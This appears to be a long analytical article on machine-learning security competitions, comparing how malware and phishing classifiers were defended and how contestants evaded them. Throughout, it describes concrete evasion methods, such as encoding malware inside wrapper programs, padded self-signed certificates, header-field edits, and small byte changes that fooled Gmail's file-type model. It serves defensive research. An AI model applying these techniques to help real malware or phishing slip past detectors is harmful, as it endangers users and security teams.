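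Since every model is worth the same number of points, attackers have good reason to begin with the weakest. In 2021, the model called submission 3 accounted for 47% of all evasions, more than eleven times as many as the winning defence. SECRET ran short of time and used old methods on the files that its main attack couldn't handle. Appending random bytes often worked against model2_thresh_90, and repacking worked against submission 3. A low evasion count may therefore mean that a defence is strong, or that attackers concentrated on easier models. This effect is limited because every file went to all six models and nobody could win by evading only the weak ones.

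An organiser could counter this by dividing each model's points for a file among the attackers who get that file past it. If ten people got a file past a weak model, each would earn a tenth of a point, while the only person to get it past a strong model would earn a whole point. The drawback is that contestants could not know their scores until the end, since each new success could lower other people's.

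Prizes affect when people stop. In 2020 Microsoft offered cloud credits of $2,500 for first place in each track, $500 for second and nothing for third. Embrace The Red describes how its author led the attack track with about 48 evasions and then rested for weeks. On the night before the deadline the author noticed a drop to fourth place, made more variations and reached 84 on the scoreboard, of which 47 survived the organisers' corrections. The effort depended on other contestants' scores, so the models got much less testing than six weeks suggests. A contestant who reached the maximum score early also had no reason to continue.

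Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) added a bonus prize for attacks that could run in Counterfit, its own tool for automated tests of AI systems. CUJO AI lists Kevin Yin as the winner. Mosquera also used Counterfit, as one of several methods. The prize was a sensible way to get reusable attacks, but these may not be the attacks most likely to beat a defence.

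### Teams that attack their own model

The Paraná team entered both tracks in 2020 and 2021, and Mosquera did so in 2021. Their own model was therefore among those they had to evade, and it accounted for a third of the available points in 2020 and a sixth in 2021. Ceschin and Botacin say in a slide headed "Attacking Ourselves" that they concentrated on evading their own model in 2020. Mosquera ran white-box attacks on his in 2021.

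The organisers encouraged people to enter both tracks. After the 2020 contest, CUJO AI reminded future participants that submitting a defence would improve their chances as attackers. A year later it wrote that the same people had led both tracks, which was no coincidence, because knowing their own defences had given them a "slight edge". This encouragement made sense for a contest that had received only two valid defences, since it gave people a reason to build one, which is harder than attacking.

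One can estimate the advantage of attacking one's own model by removing the points that each team earned that way and dividing the rest by the 250 points still available. The Paraná team earned between 32 and 50 points on its own model in 2021, which leaves 146 to 164, or 58% to 66%. Mosquera earned between 25 and 50 on his, which leaves 117 to 142, or 47% to 57%. The third-placed attacker has 38%, or at most 46% if that person had also entered a defence. The order stays the same, which supports the organisers' view. The calculation omits the benefit of using one's own model to prepare attacks on the others. SECRET reports that every file that evaded its model also evaded three of the other five.

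Letting teams enter both tracks causes more trouble in the defence track, where a team's successful attacks count against its own model. If the organisers counted Mosquera's evasions of his own defence, they made up at least 25 of its 193. Had he built his files so that his own model still caught them, it would have finished with at most 168 evasions, against 162 for the winner. If at least 32 of the evasions were his own, he would have won the defence track. He would still have come second as an attacker, with at least 117 points. The Paraná team could not have done the same without losing the attack track, because without the points from its own model it would have had at most 164, against Mosquera's 167. Nothing suggests that either of them considered holding back, but the rules could give a team that entered both tracks a reason to do so.

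Leaving a team's own attacks out of its defence's count would remove the temptation and require no extra computation. However, each defence would then face different opponents, and the best attacker's model would not be scored against the best attacker's attacks. In 2021, this would have cut the winning defence's count to 130 or less and widened its lead.

Banning dual entry would have harmed the contest much more. In 2020, the best remaining attacker had 47 points out of 150, so the contest would have tested its defences far less. In 2021, the contest would have lost either its two best attackers or its two best defences.

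The organiser could instead pay outsiders to attack each defence for the same number of hours. This would also address the shortage of attackers and their tendency to choose easy targets. With five attackers, six defences and 20 hours for each pairing, the work would take 600 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $60,000, ten times the total value of the prizes Microsoft offered in 2020.

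## Which defences held up, and against what?

PEberus, which won the 2020 defence track, caught every file that the Paraná team had padded with harmless content, but missed all 50 once the team had encoded them inside another program. The Braunschweig team built PEberus from several kinds of detector, so that an attacker who evaded one still had to evade the others. *Against All Odds* sorts these detectors into three groups: defences against attacks that exploit the gap between what a classifier reads and what Windows runs, a variety of classification models, and a stateful defence.

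### The parts of PEberus

The checks in the first group look for content in parts of a file that Windows ignores. Attackers can fill these parts with text from harmless software, which may make a classifier that reads the whole file more likely to label it harmless. Three of the checks in Mosquera's 2021 defence, which he credits to the Braunschweig team, look for extra bytes between sections, extra bytes after the last section, and duplicate sections. Such checks work regardless of what content is added, but they may also flag harmless installers.

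The second group included several decision-tree models, each trained on different features. If an attacker disguises a program's imports, for example, a model that uses other parts of the file is unaffected. PEberus also had signature rules, which match patterns found in earlier malware. They rarely flag harmless software, but an attacker can defeat a rule by changing the pattern it matches. The remaining model was monotonic, so adding content to a file could never lower its malware score.

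### A score that additions cannot lower

Suppose an ordinary model adds 0.5 to a file's score if it contains a function that encrypts files and 0.4 if it contacts an unknown server. The model also subtracts 0.2 for each phrase that is common in office software. A malicious file with both features scores 0.9, which is above the detection threshold of 0.8. If the attacker adds two office phrases, the score falls to 0.5 and the file passes. A monotonic model can't subtract anything, so the score stays at 0.9 however many phrases the attacker adds.

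A harmless backup program may also encrypt files and contact a server. If it contains the same two phrases, the ordinary model gives it 0.5 and lets it through, while the monotonic model gives it 0.9 and flags it. A threshold above 0.9 would spare the backup program but miss the malware. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate dropped by about 13%. The MalConv variant of 2019, which could count only evidence of malice, flagged over 80% of the files in a fresh Windows installation. (Part of that was due to the organisers' thresholds, since the ordinary MalConv also flagged most of them.)

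A monotonic model is not enough if additions can lower the features that it reads. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what is needed. Write P ≼ P′ if the attacker is able to turn program P into program P′. Suppose that

P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′),

so that no attack can reduce any feature, and that the model f never gives a lower score when its inputs rise. Then f(φ(P)) ≥ θ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ θ, and a file that the classifier flags stays flagged.

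The number of imported functions meets the condition if the attacker can only add functions, but proportions do not, because added content can lower them. If a certain byte value makes up 30% of a file, and the attacker doubles the file's length with other bytes, that value's share falls to 15%. The EMBER features include such proportions. Kaspersky's malware team also found that, in the EMBER features, a new section with a suitable name can cancel out the values of an existing one.

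Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections. The guarantee fails if an attacker finds a way to reduce one. For example, an attacker might lower the count of calls to one Windows function by calling an equivalent function instead. Counting calls to both functions together solves that problem, and Gimenez and colleagues built a system that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. The system protects only against the kinds of change in those examples.

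Herzog and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. Their detector for Android apps turns each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers, then keeps only the largest number in each position across all features. Suppose a suspicious feature has 0.9 in some position and three harmless ones each have −0.3. Adding them gives zero, which hides the suspicious feature, but the maximum is still 0.9. A monotonic model then computes the score from these maxima. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded this detector, and it was more accurate under attack than the others tested.

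They considered only attacks that add features, not those that remove features or obfuscate (disguise) the code. The omission matters because *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic classifiers did best against insertions, but that models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better when attackers could do either.

When the monotonic model is one of several detectors in a system, the guarantee covers only the files that model flags. If it catches 60 of 100 malicious files and the other detectors catch the remaining 40, an attacker may be able to get up to 40 files past the system by adding content to them.

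### When one alarm is enough

PEberus labelled a file malicious if any one of its detectors did. The attacker therefore had to evade all of them, but their false alarms added up. Ten detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1% each would reach the contest's 1% limit if no two flagged the same benign file, and 0.996% if their errors were independent. The combined rate would stay at 0.1% only if all ten flagged the same benign files. Detectors different enough to catch different attacks will probably raise different false alarms too.

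Requiring two alarms would produce far fewer false positives. Ten independent detectors, each with an FPR of 0.1%, would have a combined FPR of about 0.0045%. The designer could then make each detector far more sensitive, raising its FPR to about 1.5%, and still stay within the limit. But attackers would only have to evade nine of the ten detectors, and a specialised check would be useless unless another detector also raised an alarm. The one-alarm rule makes more sense for a system like PEberus, where some detectors look for a single trick.

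Applebaum's *Kipple* describes the defence that came third in 2021, which combined a main classifier for ordinary malware with others that specialised in particular kinds of evasive malware. This combination did better than one classifier retrained on evasive files. The classifiers need not share the false-positive allowance equally. Applebaum's notes on the code and data, also titled *kipple*, say that a program searched for combinations of thresholds that gave a joint false positive rate of 1%.

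One of the specialists at first flagged every benign program in Applebaum's own collection. The tool that generated its malicious training files had used those programs as templates, so the classifier had learned to associate them with malware. Applebaum raised its threshold to 0.85 and made the defence accept any file whose fingerprint was on a list of known benign files. The list helps only with exact copies of those files, so it could improve the measured FPR without making the classifier better on other software.

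### Remembering earlier files

PEberus also compared each new file with its nearest neighbour among earlier files. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the defence rejects a query or bans the account if the query's similarity to any stored query exceeds a threshold. The idea is that an attacker searching for an evasion has to submit many versions of the same file.

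Harmless inputs can also resemble each other, which can cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive pictures from a security camera. In MLSEC, the risk arose in the admission test, which included benign files. If PEberus had stored every file, five versions of one harmless program could have caused four false alarms, and the team might have failed the test. The team therefore had PEberus store only files it had judged malicious.

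This solves the problem as long as PEberus classifies the first version correctly. If it wrongly flags that version, it stores the file, and the other four may set off alarms as well. The rule also helps a successful attacker, because a file that PEberus accepts never enters the store and the attacker can safely build on it. Applebaum's defence was more selective still, storing a file only if one particular model of its three had flagged it.

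Stateful defences have worked well on images, where one called Blacklight cut the success rate of some attacks to zero, but less well on malware. In *MalProtect*'s tests (2023), a query attack evaded ordinary malware classifiers more than 70% of the time on average, and still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases when a stateful defence from earlier research protected them. *MalProtect*'s own system, which checks more than the similarity between queries, kept the rate to about 18% at worst. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers who know about a similarity check can adjust the size of their changes so that no two queries are too alike.

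### What got past PEberus

Ceschin and colleagues report how the Paraná team's files did at each stage of its attack, so the three defences of 2020 can be compared.

| Change to the 50 files | Evaded the EMBER model | Evaded needforspeed | Evaded PEberus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless text and random bytes appended | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden in a program that imitates the Windows Calculator | 50 | 50 | 21 |
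| Hidden in the same way, with the malware encoded | 50 | 50 | 50 |

PEberus was clearly the strongest against the unencoded files. The team's wrapper programs were nearly identical except for the malware inside, so the team concluded that PEberus must be recognising parts of the malware itself. Encoding the malware removed those parts.

*Against All Odds* treats this as a limit of static analysis. Once an attacker has encoded the malware, its code and text are unreadable until the wrapper runs, so a classifier that doesn't run the file can judge only the wrapper. Monotonicity doesn't help, because the attacker has removed the suspicious features instead of outweighing them. In the 2019 contest, for example, SECRET got all 50 files past the MalConv variant by hiding them in droppers, even though that model could count only evidence of malice.

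Ceschin and colleagues suggest that future classifiers extract hidden programs and try to guess the key used to encode them. The team's first encoding combined every byte of the malware with the same one-byte key, which left only 255 keys to try. But an attacker can easily switch to a longer key, and the contest's limit of five seconds per file left little time for guessing.

The wrappers should also have been a good target for the stateful check. PEberus caught 29 of the unencoded ones, and if it stored them, it had close relatives to compare with the later, encoded versions. Those versions still passed, so they must have been too different from the stored files for the check to flag them. Ceschin and colleagues measured similarity with another tool and found that wrapping made more of the files resemble each other, but encoding lowered the similarity scores.

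Self-signed certificates got past PEberus on 18% of files, which is nine if the percentage refers to all 50. Embrace The Red describes signatures containing thousands of repetitions of reassuring words such as "Microsoft" and "Safe". One signature almost doubled the size of its file, from 0.124 to 0.235 megabytes. It is odd that this worked when appended text, which also adds harmless content, had failed completely. This may be because a signature normally sits at the end of a file, after the last section, so a check for extra data there has to make an exception to avoid flagging every signed program. The monotonic model can't have flagged the files that got through before they were signed, unless the attacker also removed something from them.

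Signatures also fooled needforspeed in a few cases. SECRET describes this as surprising, in the belief that the model didn't use signature data, but needforspeed's published feature list includes whether a file has a signature.

### Mosquera's six layers

Mosquera had read about the 2020 contest and concluded that attackers would get past any defence in the end. He therefore designed his 2021 entry to delay them, by forcing them to spend more queries and sandbox runs. Each file went through six layers:

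1. a stateful check against malware that the learned models had already caught;
2. a decision-tree model trained on EMBER;
3. rules for ten kinds of anomaly;
4. two models that read only the section where the program starts running;
5. a decision-tree model trained on SOREL;
6. a randomised group of neural networks.

His stateful check compares files using a fingerprint computed only from parts that are hard to change without breaking the program, such as the contents of the first section. Similar contents have similar fingerprints, so an attacker can't evade the check by appending text or adding sections at the end. The rules include the three checks from PEberus and several new ones, such as a search for programs encoded as base64 text, one of the encodings that had beaten PEberus.

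Randomness in the last layer makes it harder for an attacker to learn from a verdict, since the same file may get a different one next time. But this also means that a rejected file may pass if the attacker resubmits it. Suppose the layer picks one of ten networks at random for each query, and a file fools three of them. The file passes 30% of the time, and an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested several published defences that switch between models. New attack strategies aimed at these defences raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over earlier attacks.

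Mosquera doesn't report how many queries attackers used against his defence alone, so it is hard to tell whether the layers slowed them down. The winning attacker needed only 600 for all six defences. According to SECRET, Mosquera's defence stopped just one or two of the wrapped files that had evaded the team's own model. The team suspected that the defence had recognised bytes of the encoded malware, and expected that a different key would have got those files through too, but ran out of time to try.

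### A single forest

The Paraná team's classifiers were much simpler. Needforspeed was a random forest that used header values, counts of certain strings, and the names of libraries and functions. Its only special protection against evasion was its threshold. It kept only the 300 most common words from each list of names, so it ignored unusual functions.

The 2021 winner, called secret, was again a random forest, without rules, extra models or a memory. The team dropped the string counts because attackers can easily add strings to a file. It also replaced the 300 words per list with 50,000 positions and used a hash function to assign each name to one of them. A name that never occurred in training therefore still had a position, though it might share that position with other names.

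SECRET tested these changes on evasive files from the earlier contests. The 2020 model caught 0.31% of them. Removing the string counts and adding some lists of names raised this to 11.65%, and adding hashing raised it to 27.48%. None of the three versions raised a false alarm. If the test used all 644 evasive files from 2019 and 2020, the percentages correspond to 2, 75 and 177 files. SECRET partly attributes the second result to the additional lists, but the code it published in 2020 already contains the three lists it names. Removing the string counts may therefore account for the whole increase from 0.31% to 11.65%.

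The 0.31% figure is hard to reconcile with the team's report from the previous year, in which the same model caught 88.91% of the 594 files from 2019. The most likely explanation is a difference in thresholds. Needforspeed ran with a threshold of 80%, while the later comparison may have used the default of 50%. If so, the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of features.

SECRET reports that the model trained on EMBER alone still missed a very large share of the evasive files, so the 50 evasive files that the team then added to the training data must have contributed a lot to the final version's low miss rate. That version also flagged most benign software from outside Windows, so its first place is weak evidence that its design was good.

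Even so, the comparison suggests that leaving out features that appended text can change is a simple defence against it. Appending text to a file changes none of the features that secret kept. In 2021, Kaspersky's added content failed against five of the six models, and Kaspersky thought that those five either ignored the features it had changed or had rules to neutralise them. Ignoring part of a file is riskier when that part can contain code, as Kaspersky had shown by testing the model that ignored a file's last sections.

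### Which components earned their place?

An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures the difference, would answer this question. *Against All Odds* reports no ablation for PEberus, and Mosquera reports none for his six layers. Applebaum compared a whole portfolio with a retrained classifier, which doesn't show how much each part contributed. SECRET's comparison of features comes closest, but it covers only the features, not the team's last two changes, which were to the training data and the threshold.

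The results for each attack only slightly narrow down which part of PEberus was responsible. It caught all the files with appended text, including 36 that evaded the EMBER model. The checks for unused space, the monotonic model, or one of the trees that use features unaffected by the text may have caught them, and any of the three would have been enough.

The organisers could have settled much of this with files they already had. PEberus caught 221 of the 286 validated samples, and a log of which detectors flagged each one would show how many catches depended on a single component. The same log for the benign test files would show how many false alarms each component added. The organisers would also have to test combinations, because two components that always flag the same files would both look useless in this count, even if removing both let many files through. Replaying old attacks would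 also underestimate a component's contribution, because it would miss attacks that the component had discouraged. If PEberus had lacked its checks for unused space, attackers who gave up on appended text after a few failures would have had a reason to continue.

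## How did attackers succeed, and do their methods work outside the contest?

Successful attackers in the malware tracks mostly changed what a classifier reads without changing the program's behavior. They added harmless content, altered header fields, attached signatures they had made themselves, or hid the malware inside another program. The features a classifier uses largely determine which of these changes fool it.

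| Change to the file | Weakness it exploits | Features it changes | Features it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding harmless content | The classifier counts material that the program never uses | Byte proportions, text, imports, file size | Those computed from the program's own code |
| Altering header fields | The classifier relies on fields that Windows ignores | Timestamps, checksums, declared sizes | Code, text and imports |
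| Adding a signature | The features record that a signature exists, not whether anyone trusts its issuer | Signature data, text, file size | Code and imports |
| Concealing the malware | A static classifier can't read encoded code | Almost all static features | Behaviour when the program runs |

Adding harmless content was the least reliable of the four methods. It worked well against the EMBER model in 2020 but never against PEberus, and a year later Kaspersky found that it fooled only one of six models.

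Header fields were a better target. Mosquera altered them systematically and found several that Windows ignores but that strongly affected models trained on EMBER and SOREL. Changing one of these, the declared size of the program's code, was rarely enough to evade detection, but it made other changes much more likely to work. Kaspersky replaced all the sections of a clean program with sections from malware, and three of the six contest models still classified the result as clean. Those three evidently gave more weight to the headers and tables than to the contents. According to *Against All Odds*, the PEberus team had removed the header features from its EMBER-based models because early tests showed how easily an attacker could manipulate them.

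Embrace The Red describes how the runner-up of 2020 first tried to disguise programs by swapping machine instructions for equivalent ones, which hardly affected the scores. The runner-up then tried digitally signing the files, which lowered the scores sharply, at least on the EMBER model.

Attackers won the malware track through concealment in both 2020 and 2021. CUJO AI reports that in 2020 the Paraná team got past two of the three models with one encoding and unused imports, and past the third with a different encoding. Encrypted data looks random, and classifiers can measure randomness, so the choice of encoding matters even when the classifier can't decode the data. Balazs expected malware authors to make their encoded data look more like ordinary text.

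### Expert knowledge or optimisation?

*Against All Odds* says most attackers in 2020 seem to have built their samples "with no concept of learning in the back". It calls the attacks expert-driven, citing hidden payloads and self-signed certificates as examples. Both would also make sense against an antivirus program that uses no machine learning.

This describes the attackers' main ideas fairly well, but not so well how they carried them out. The Embrace The Red blogger ran the files through optimisation code the organisers had supplied, then signed the version with the best score. The Paraná team practised on models from the previous contest. At least one attack used a genetic algorithm to choose harmless content to add, but none of the samples from this systematic attack on a learned model evaded PEberus. Only five attackers succeeded, and CUJO AI mentions that the organisers had recommended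 signing and unused imports. The attackers' choices may therefore reflect the contest's guidance as much as how attackers think.

Mosquera's 2021 entry looks like the best evidence for the opposing view. He used Bayesian optimisation to choose among twelve kinds of change. This method estimates from the results so far how each change affects the score, then tries the most promising combination. He also used SHAP, which divides a model's score among its features to show which ones make a file look malicious. He practised on surrogate models and preferred changes that worked on many files to changes tailored to one. He led for most of the contest and finished second.

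However, he also ran concealed malware from memory, as the winners did. He doesn't report how many evasions each method produced, so his result can't show that optimisation caused them.

Kaspersky's malware team combined the two approaches. After its gradient attack failed, the team trained another surrogate model and used Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, to find the features that mattered most. In that model, for example, an older timestamp made a file look cleaner. The team then picked the important features that it could change without breaking a program and worked out by hand how to change them, which required knowing the file format. Kaspersky concluded that simple changes based on rules of thumb had been the winning tactic.

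The tie-break on query counts also favoured experts, because an automated search usually needs many queries. The fourth-placed phishing contestant in 2021 had the same score as the top three. Apruzzese and colleagues think this contestant relied on automation and probably put in little human effort.

Optimisation was much more prominent in the 2022 face recognition track, which had no query limit or tie-break and did not require entrants to keep a program working. Adversa AI reports that the winner pasted parts of one celebrity's photograph onto another's, then improved the result with Square Attack, a published method that alters square patches of an image. This last step took several hours and raised the total score by 0.0005%. The runner-up used gradients from a group of surrogate models. The two scored 89.999912 and 89.999494 out of 90. The entrants in third place scored 89.998329 using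 only pasting, with adjustments to position, size and transparency, so optimisation decided the top places but was not needed to defeat the model.

Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Learning to Look Benign*. They trained a malware detector on the lists of functions that programs import, then added 20 imports to each malicious file's list. The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before the change and 87% after random imports were added. Adding imports common in a chosen kind of harmless software, such as office tools, lowered the rate to 69%. When a neural network chose the imports for each file, the rate fell to 30%.

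Choosing common imports is roughly what an expert might do without access to a model, so optimisation had a large advantage here. But the test favoured optimisation, because the detector used only imports and the attackers had representative training data. Against a defence that also uses headers, code and text, 20 well-chosen imports would probably achieve less. The network's success rate also had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across training runs.

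### Why did the phishing classifiers fall more easily?

In 2021, four of the nine contestants in the phishing track got full marks, but none in the malware track did. Together, the phishing contestants earned 65% of the possible points, and the ten listed malware contestants earned 31%.

The successful methods that contestants published all relied on concealment. The Kaspersky team encoded the phishing page, mixed the pieces with verses from the Bible, and had a script rebuild the page in the visitor's browser. Ryan Reeves hid his encoded pages in a copy of a harmless website. The organisers' own test solution, which CUJO AI describes, also combined encoding with snippets from popular sites. The classifiers read the HTML before any script had run, so they judged mostly the harmless material. The organisers had restricted droppers in the malware track that year, but a phishing page only had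 to look unchanged.

The seven classifiers were also much alike. The organisers expected any given trick to beat a model on every page or on none, which would make the contest dull, so they built a series of increasingly difficult models. The first used all the features unchanged. Each later model limited more of the features to a fixed range, so that extreme values no longer helped. For example, an attacker might add 50,000 words to a page because a model treats a large amount of ordinary text as a sign that the page is harmless. If the model limits the count to 2,000, the rest have no effect. An attack that keeps every feature within a normal range is unaffected by such limits and can beat the whole series.

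Kaspersky's scores fit this account. Adding a large block of hidden Wikipedia text fooled only the first three models. The final version of the team's hardest page scored 0.017 on each of the first four models and between 0.072 and 0.076 on the other three, all below the limit of 0.1. The six malware classifiers, by contrast, came from several teams and differed in design, and a trick that fooled one often failed on another.

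Phishing contestants also had practical advantages. They saw scores instead of verdicts, and they could check a page's appearance in their own browsers, which is easier than building a malware sandbox.

Attackers succeeded even though the threshold was not lenient. When Kaspersky's team submitted ordinary web pages, including some from Wikipedia, four of the seven models scored them well above 0.1. To evade those four models, a phishing page had to score lower than these ordinary pages did.

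In 2022 the organisers addressed the main weakness. A program interpreted each page and extracted its Document Object Model (DOM), the structure of headings, forms and other elements that a browser builds from the HTML and its scripts. Some of the new models learned from the DOM, where the decoded phishing page is visible. CUJO AI says the earlier attacks then stopped working, but Adversa AI says the phishing system proved susceptible to evasion. CUJO AI's closing post names the phishing winners without giving their scores, so it is hard to tell how much harder the track became. With eight models and ten pages, the maximum was 80 points. Contestants could still earn some of these with the earlier attacks if they worked on the models that did not use the DOM.

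The DOM matches what a victim sees more closely than raw HTML does, but not exactly. For example, a login page made of pictures has few revealing words in its DOM. Kaspersky says real anti-phishing products don't rely on HTML alone. They can also use signals that are harder to fake, such as the age of the domain, which an attacker can't change by editing the page.

### What do attackers do outside contests?

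Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use the optimised attacks common in research. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then turned to a security company whose phishing detector compares pictures of web pages with the sites they might be imitating. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 of them, from the 40 most imitated sites, as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The other pages they reviewed had confused it for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or an unfamiliar background.

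The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. The attackers changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20. They left the company's name out of 16. Such tricks stop software from reading text in a picture, and phishers have used some of them for decades. None of the pages showed signs of a gradient-based attack.

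The researchers admit that they can't prove how an attacker made a page. Their sample is also limited to pages the detector was uncertain about. If an optimised attack had made the detector confidently classify a page as harmless, no analyst would have reviewed it. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that better ones are rare.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission times for the 2021 phishing track and found that query counts gave a misleading picture of effort there too. Reeves, working alone, finished by day 12 with 608 queries. Kaspersky's two-person team needed only 320, but submitted its last page on day 42. If everyone had worked throughout, Kaspersky's team would have put in 84 person-days and Reeves 12. Nobody knows how many hours they worked, and Kaspersky's team had partly been waiting to see how others did.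 Still, a criminal who wanted a working page would probably have preferred finishing in 12 days to using 288 fewer queries.

Attackers also learn less from real systems than from contest classifiers. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, which check whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, whether it behaves like a normal user's, and finally whether the content is forbidden. Only the last layer resembles a contest classifier. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the first may stop rapid repeated queries. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the main expense for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than optimisation.

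Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should study attacks on whole systems, count human time as a cost, and work more closely with industry. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. According to a poster summarising the work, real attackers may compute gradients, but the team cannot yet prove that they do.

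### Do contest files evade commercial products?

After the 2020 contest, Balazs uploaded the first ten of its malware samples to the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, along with the winning team's versions and two simple alterations of his own. One added sections of meaningless data. The other used WinRAR, a common compression program, to put the malware in a self-extracting archive, which unpacks itself when opened. CUJO AI reports the average share of engines that flagged each version.

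| Version of the ten files | Average detection | Fall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79% | |
| Meaningless sections added | 65% | 14 |
| Winning team's version | 62% | 17 |
| Self-extracting archive | 53% | 26 |

The winning team's altered files had evaded all three contest models every time, but most commercial engines still caught them. Against those engines, they did only three points better than files with meaningless data added. Putting files in an ordinary archive worked better than either method, although it doesn't attack machine learning. Some traditional engines and some based on machine learning missed altered files.

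The test is limited because it used only ten files, and Balazs took the first ten instead of a random selection. Antivirus companies also keep fingerprints of known malware, and changing even one byte of a file defeats an exact match. Part of each fall in detections may therefore have nothing to do with the method. Testing files with one harmless byte changed would have shown how large that part is. The averages also hide that a few engines flagged the winning version of a file but not the original.

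The percentages also don't show how many computers the malware would infect. The engines on VirusTotal can differ from the products that customers install, which may also watch what a program does when it runs. The archive is a dropper, so antivirus software gets a second chance to detect the malware once it is on disk. Balazs chose the archive to imitate an attack on a gateway, a product that checks files on their way into a network, often without running them. The fall from 79% to 53% is more relevant to gateways, though it is still based on ten files.

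Dautartas and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, also with ten files. When they added 50 chosen imports to each file, the average number of engines flagging a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3 out of about 71 (from 69% to 31%). The number fell for every file, by between 31% and 75%. The neural network that chose the imports had never been trained against these engines.

This is a larger effect than Balazs found, but the imports may not explain all of it. To add them to real files, the researchers also built a new import table, added a section of code, and redirected every original import through it. They didn't upload files rebuilt the same way but with random imports, so their test can't separate the effect of the chosen imports from that of the rebuilding. They acknowledge that the test also doesn't cover detection while a program runs. Average detection also fell by about half when Scano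 and colleagues tested Android apps on VirusTotal.

The strongest recent evidence about a deployed product comes from Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify an attachment's type and choose a specialised malware scanner for it. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF malware scanner may never check it, so an attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

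Magika looked at only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and only considered places such as comments, where changes would not affect how the file worked. By changing at most 13 bytes, they fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file types. They then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived.

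Nasr and colleagues present this as a case where computing gradients would serve an attacker better than simpler changes. It is an exception to the pattern that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, but the conditions favoured the attack. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same model, so the researchers had white-box access. They demonstrated the attack with one PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners already missed it. They also had to send it without its usual file extension, so some recipients' computers might not open it.

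Contestants in 2020 had a similar advantage with the public EMBER model, while the other targets were hidden. The Gmail researchers measured how much hiding a model helps. They trained a second version of Magika from a different random starting point and attacked it with files prepared on the first. With ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. Preparing the files on several surrogate models restored much of the lost success, so a private copy of a public design gave only limited protection. The researchers therefore developed a stronger defence, which Google has since deployed in Gmail. Against it, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

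## Can automated attacks stand in for human attackers?

Only five people evaded any classifier in MLSEC 2020, so the ranking of the defences depended on what those five tried. An organiser can instead write an attack program and run it against every defence, as the organisers of the Robust Android Malware Detection competition did in 2025. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues ran the contest from the University of Cagliari in Italy for ELSA, an EU research project on safe and secure AI, and gave out the awards at the SaTML conference that April. In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, they explain that detectors lose accuracy quickly as apps change, and that slightly altered malware can get past them.

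### One attack for every entry

The contest had three tracks. In Track 1, the program attacked in feature space, changing only the numbers that a classifier reads. These 1,461,078 features came from DREBIN, an Android malware detector from 2014. Each is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 if it doesn't. The program could change at most 25, 50 or 100 of them. In Track 2, it altered the apps themselves, again by up to 100 features. Track 3 had no attacker and measured how well detectors coped with newer apps.

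Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The tests for the first two tracks used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A defence could flag at most 1% of the benign apps, or 50. Track 1 ranked the defences that met this limit by their true positive rate after 100 changes. Ties went to the higher true positive rate after 50 changes, then 25, then none, and finally to the lower false positive rate.

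According to ELSA, an app counted as benign if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did. The organisers left out apps flagged by one to nine engines, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many difficult cases. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that the misclassification rate for malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9% when they required four engines, rather than two, to flag an app.

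*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the winning team's paper, describes the attack in an appendix. It is a genetic algorithm that starts with lists of changes based on features found in benign apps. It applies each list to a malicious app, gets a score from the classifier, and keeps the lists that give the lowest scores. It then swaps changes between lists, replaces a few at random, and repeats until the app evades detection or the algorithm reaches its limit on rounds. Some types of feature can only be added, because removing them might break the app.

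ELLIS's announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, told entrants to run the supplied code themselves and submit the results. The organisers therefore needed no human attackers and little computing power, though they reserved the right to check any entry. The rules describe the Track 1 attacker as someone who knows the model itself, but the attack program is weaker because it uses only the model's scores.

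The table gives the share of malware that each defence caught. SecSVM and DREBIN were baselines. DeepTrust did not officially enter Track 2, which C-PCT won.

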